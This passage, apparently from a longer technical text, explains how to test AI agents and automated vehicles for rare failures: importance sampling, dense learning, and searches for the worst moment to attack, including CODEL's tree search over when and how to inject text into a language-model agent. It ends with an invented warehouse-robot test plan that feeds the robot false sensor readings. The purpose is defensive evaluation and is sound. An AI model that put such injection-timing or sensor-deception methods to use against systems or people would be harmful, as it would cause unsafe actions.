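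The test must still sample every situation that could cause a failure. If the tester placed all 100 attacks inside the known window, the test would miss any second window elsewhere, and the estimate would be too low. If half the attacks are outside the known window, a failure there has a weight of 1.92, so a single one would raise the estimate by about 1.9 percentage points. A jump that large suggests that the tester has misjudged where failures can occur.

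Uesato and colleagues also used their failure predictor with importance sampling to estimate failure rates. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 percent confidence, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the driving agent, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the standing agent. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold reductions for finding one failure. Estimating a rate is harder because the test has to cover every way of failing.

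Random tests can also fail to show which system is better. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the standing agent, 36 never failed in the random tests, so those tests could not rank them. The guided tests quickly exposed the weaker versions and made the choice more than three times as reliable as it was with random tests.

In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan applied a related idea to a real automated car on test tracks. The car reacted through augmented reality to simulated vehicles that had learned when to make dangerous maneuvers. Most moments in traffic are useless for training these vehicles, so the researchers removed the uneventful ones from the data and joined the critical ones together, a method they call dense learning. Mcity, the university's vehicle research center, gives another driver running a red light as an example of a critical moment.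 Dense learning made the tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary simulated traffic, and weighting the results kept the estimated crash rate unbiased.

That crash rate describes ordinary traffic, including its rare dangerous moments. It doesn't predict how often an attacker would cause a crash, because records of normal driving don't show how likely someone is to put a false stop sign on a billboard.

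### Newer searches

Recent work extends these methods from testing to training. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Feng and colleagues that uses dense learning to make automated vehicles safer. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes measuring risk throughout a simulated drive, so that a learning system gets frequent feedback instead of waiting for rare crashes.

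Other new methods search directly over the timing of an attack. Zhang and colleagues describe WMAttack, which tests agents with world models. It varies the type of attack, the size of the perturbation and the schedule within a fixed computing budget, and it finds stronger attacks than those researchers had chosen by hand.

The CODEL method applies tree search, the technique that Lee and colleagues used for aircraft, to language-model agents. It chooses the turn in which the agent reads the injected text, then the attack method, then the wording. The search returns most often to choices with a high value of

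share of successful attacks × average normalized latency,

plus a bonus for choices it has rarely tried. Yang and colleagues then train the agent on the attacks that succeeded and repeat the search against the improved agent. Across their tests, this reduced the attack success rate from 36.4 to 4.2 percent.

This search misses attacks that take effect in the same turn, because their latency is zero and so they score zero even if they always work. The formula also leaves out how much harm an attack causes, so a general security test would do better to search for attacks with a high expected loss and report latency separately.

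### What a worst-moment search exaggerates

Searching for the worst moment to attack shows that a failure exists and what conditions produce it, but not how often it will occur. For an attack, the frequency depends on how well the attacker can recognize that moment. A developer who presents the search result as a probability would exaggerate the risk, because few real attackers have a simulator, a copy of the system and thousands of attempts.

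Suppose an attack works in 90 percent of trials at any point in a 2-second window of a 50-second run, and never outside that window. The table shows how the success rate depends on the attacker's timing.

| Attacker's ability to time the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Always finds the window | 90% |
| Finds it half the time and otherwise misses | 45% |
| Attacks at a random instant | 3.6% |

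None of these rates is the true risk by itself. A developer should measure how often someone with realistic information can find the window, then combine that with an estimate, usually a guess, of how often anyone will try. Even without that estimate, the developer can use the 90 percent figure to see which moment needs protection.

A search for the worst moment can also overstate an attack's success rate by chance. Suppose an attack has the same 10 percent success rate at 50 different moments, and a tester tries it ten times at each. In 97 percent of such searches, the measured success rate will be 30 percent or higher for at least one moment. The tester should therefore choose the worst moment from one set of trials and measure its success rate in a new set.

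### A test plan for a warehouse robot

The following plan tests a simulated warehouse robot that has to stop at a crossing when someone is in it. Each run lasts 50 seconds. A hazard occurs if the robot enters the crossing while a person is there. All the results are invented.

1. **Find the window.** Save the simulation every half second. From each saved point, run it 20 times normally and 20 times with a forced decision to cross. The window consists of the points where the forced decision raises the chance of a hazard by more than 5 percentage points.
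2. **Find the minimum deception.** Stop forcing the decision and give the robot false readings that the crossing is empty. Shorten them until the robot no longer decides to cross.
3. **Measure the time to hazard.** Run 200 new trials at the worst moment, without the detector, and record the time from the first false reading to the hazard.
4. **Measure the response time.** Repeat the trials with the detector on and the clock running. Record when the alarm sounds and when the robot has stopped.
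5. **Measure recovery.** In the trials without the detector, count how often the robot stops safely by itself after the false readings end, and how long it takes.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Window length | 2 seconds |
| Minimum deception | 0.6 seconds |
| Median time to hazard | 1.8 seconds |
| Median response time | 1.6 seconds (0.7 to the alarm, 0.9 to stop) |
| Recovery without help | 76 of 200 trials, a median of 1 second after the false readings end |
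| Hazards without the detector | 124 of 200 trials |
| Hazards with the detector | 38 of 200 trials |

The median response is faster than the median hazard, but 19 percent of the 200 trials still end in a hazard because both times vary and some slow responses coincide with fast hazards. With this many trials, the true rate for an attack at this moment is probably between 14 and 25 percent. A randomly timed attack would put the robot's wrong decision within the window in only about 4 percent of runs, so a test with randomly timed attacks might well have missed the problem.

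For an agent that uses tools, the tester can measure most of these quantities in steps. The tester finds the window by replaying the run from saved steps, and the time to hazard by counting the steps from the injection to the first harmful action. The tester must still measure response time in clock time if the outside world can change before the agent or its monitor responds.

The developer could make the robot approach the crossing at half speed. If it then took 2.4 seconds instead of 1.2 to reach the crossing after its wrong decision, the time to hazard would rise from 1.8 to 3 seconds, giving the detector more time. But a slower robot would also spend longer near the crossing, which might lengthen the attacker's window. The developer would have to repeat the whole plan, including the search for the window, instead of just retesting the old worst moment.
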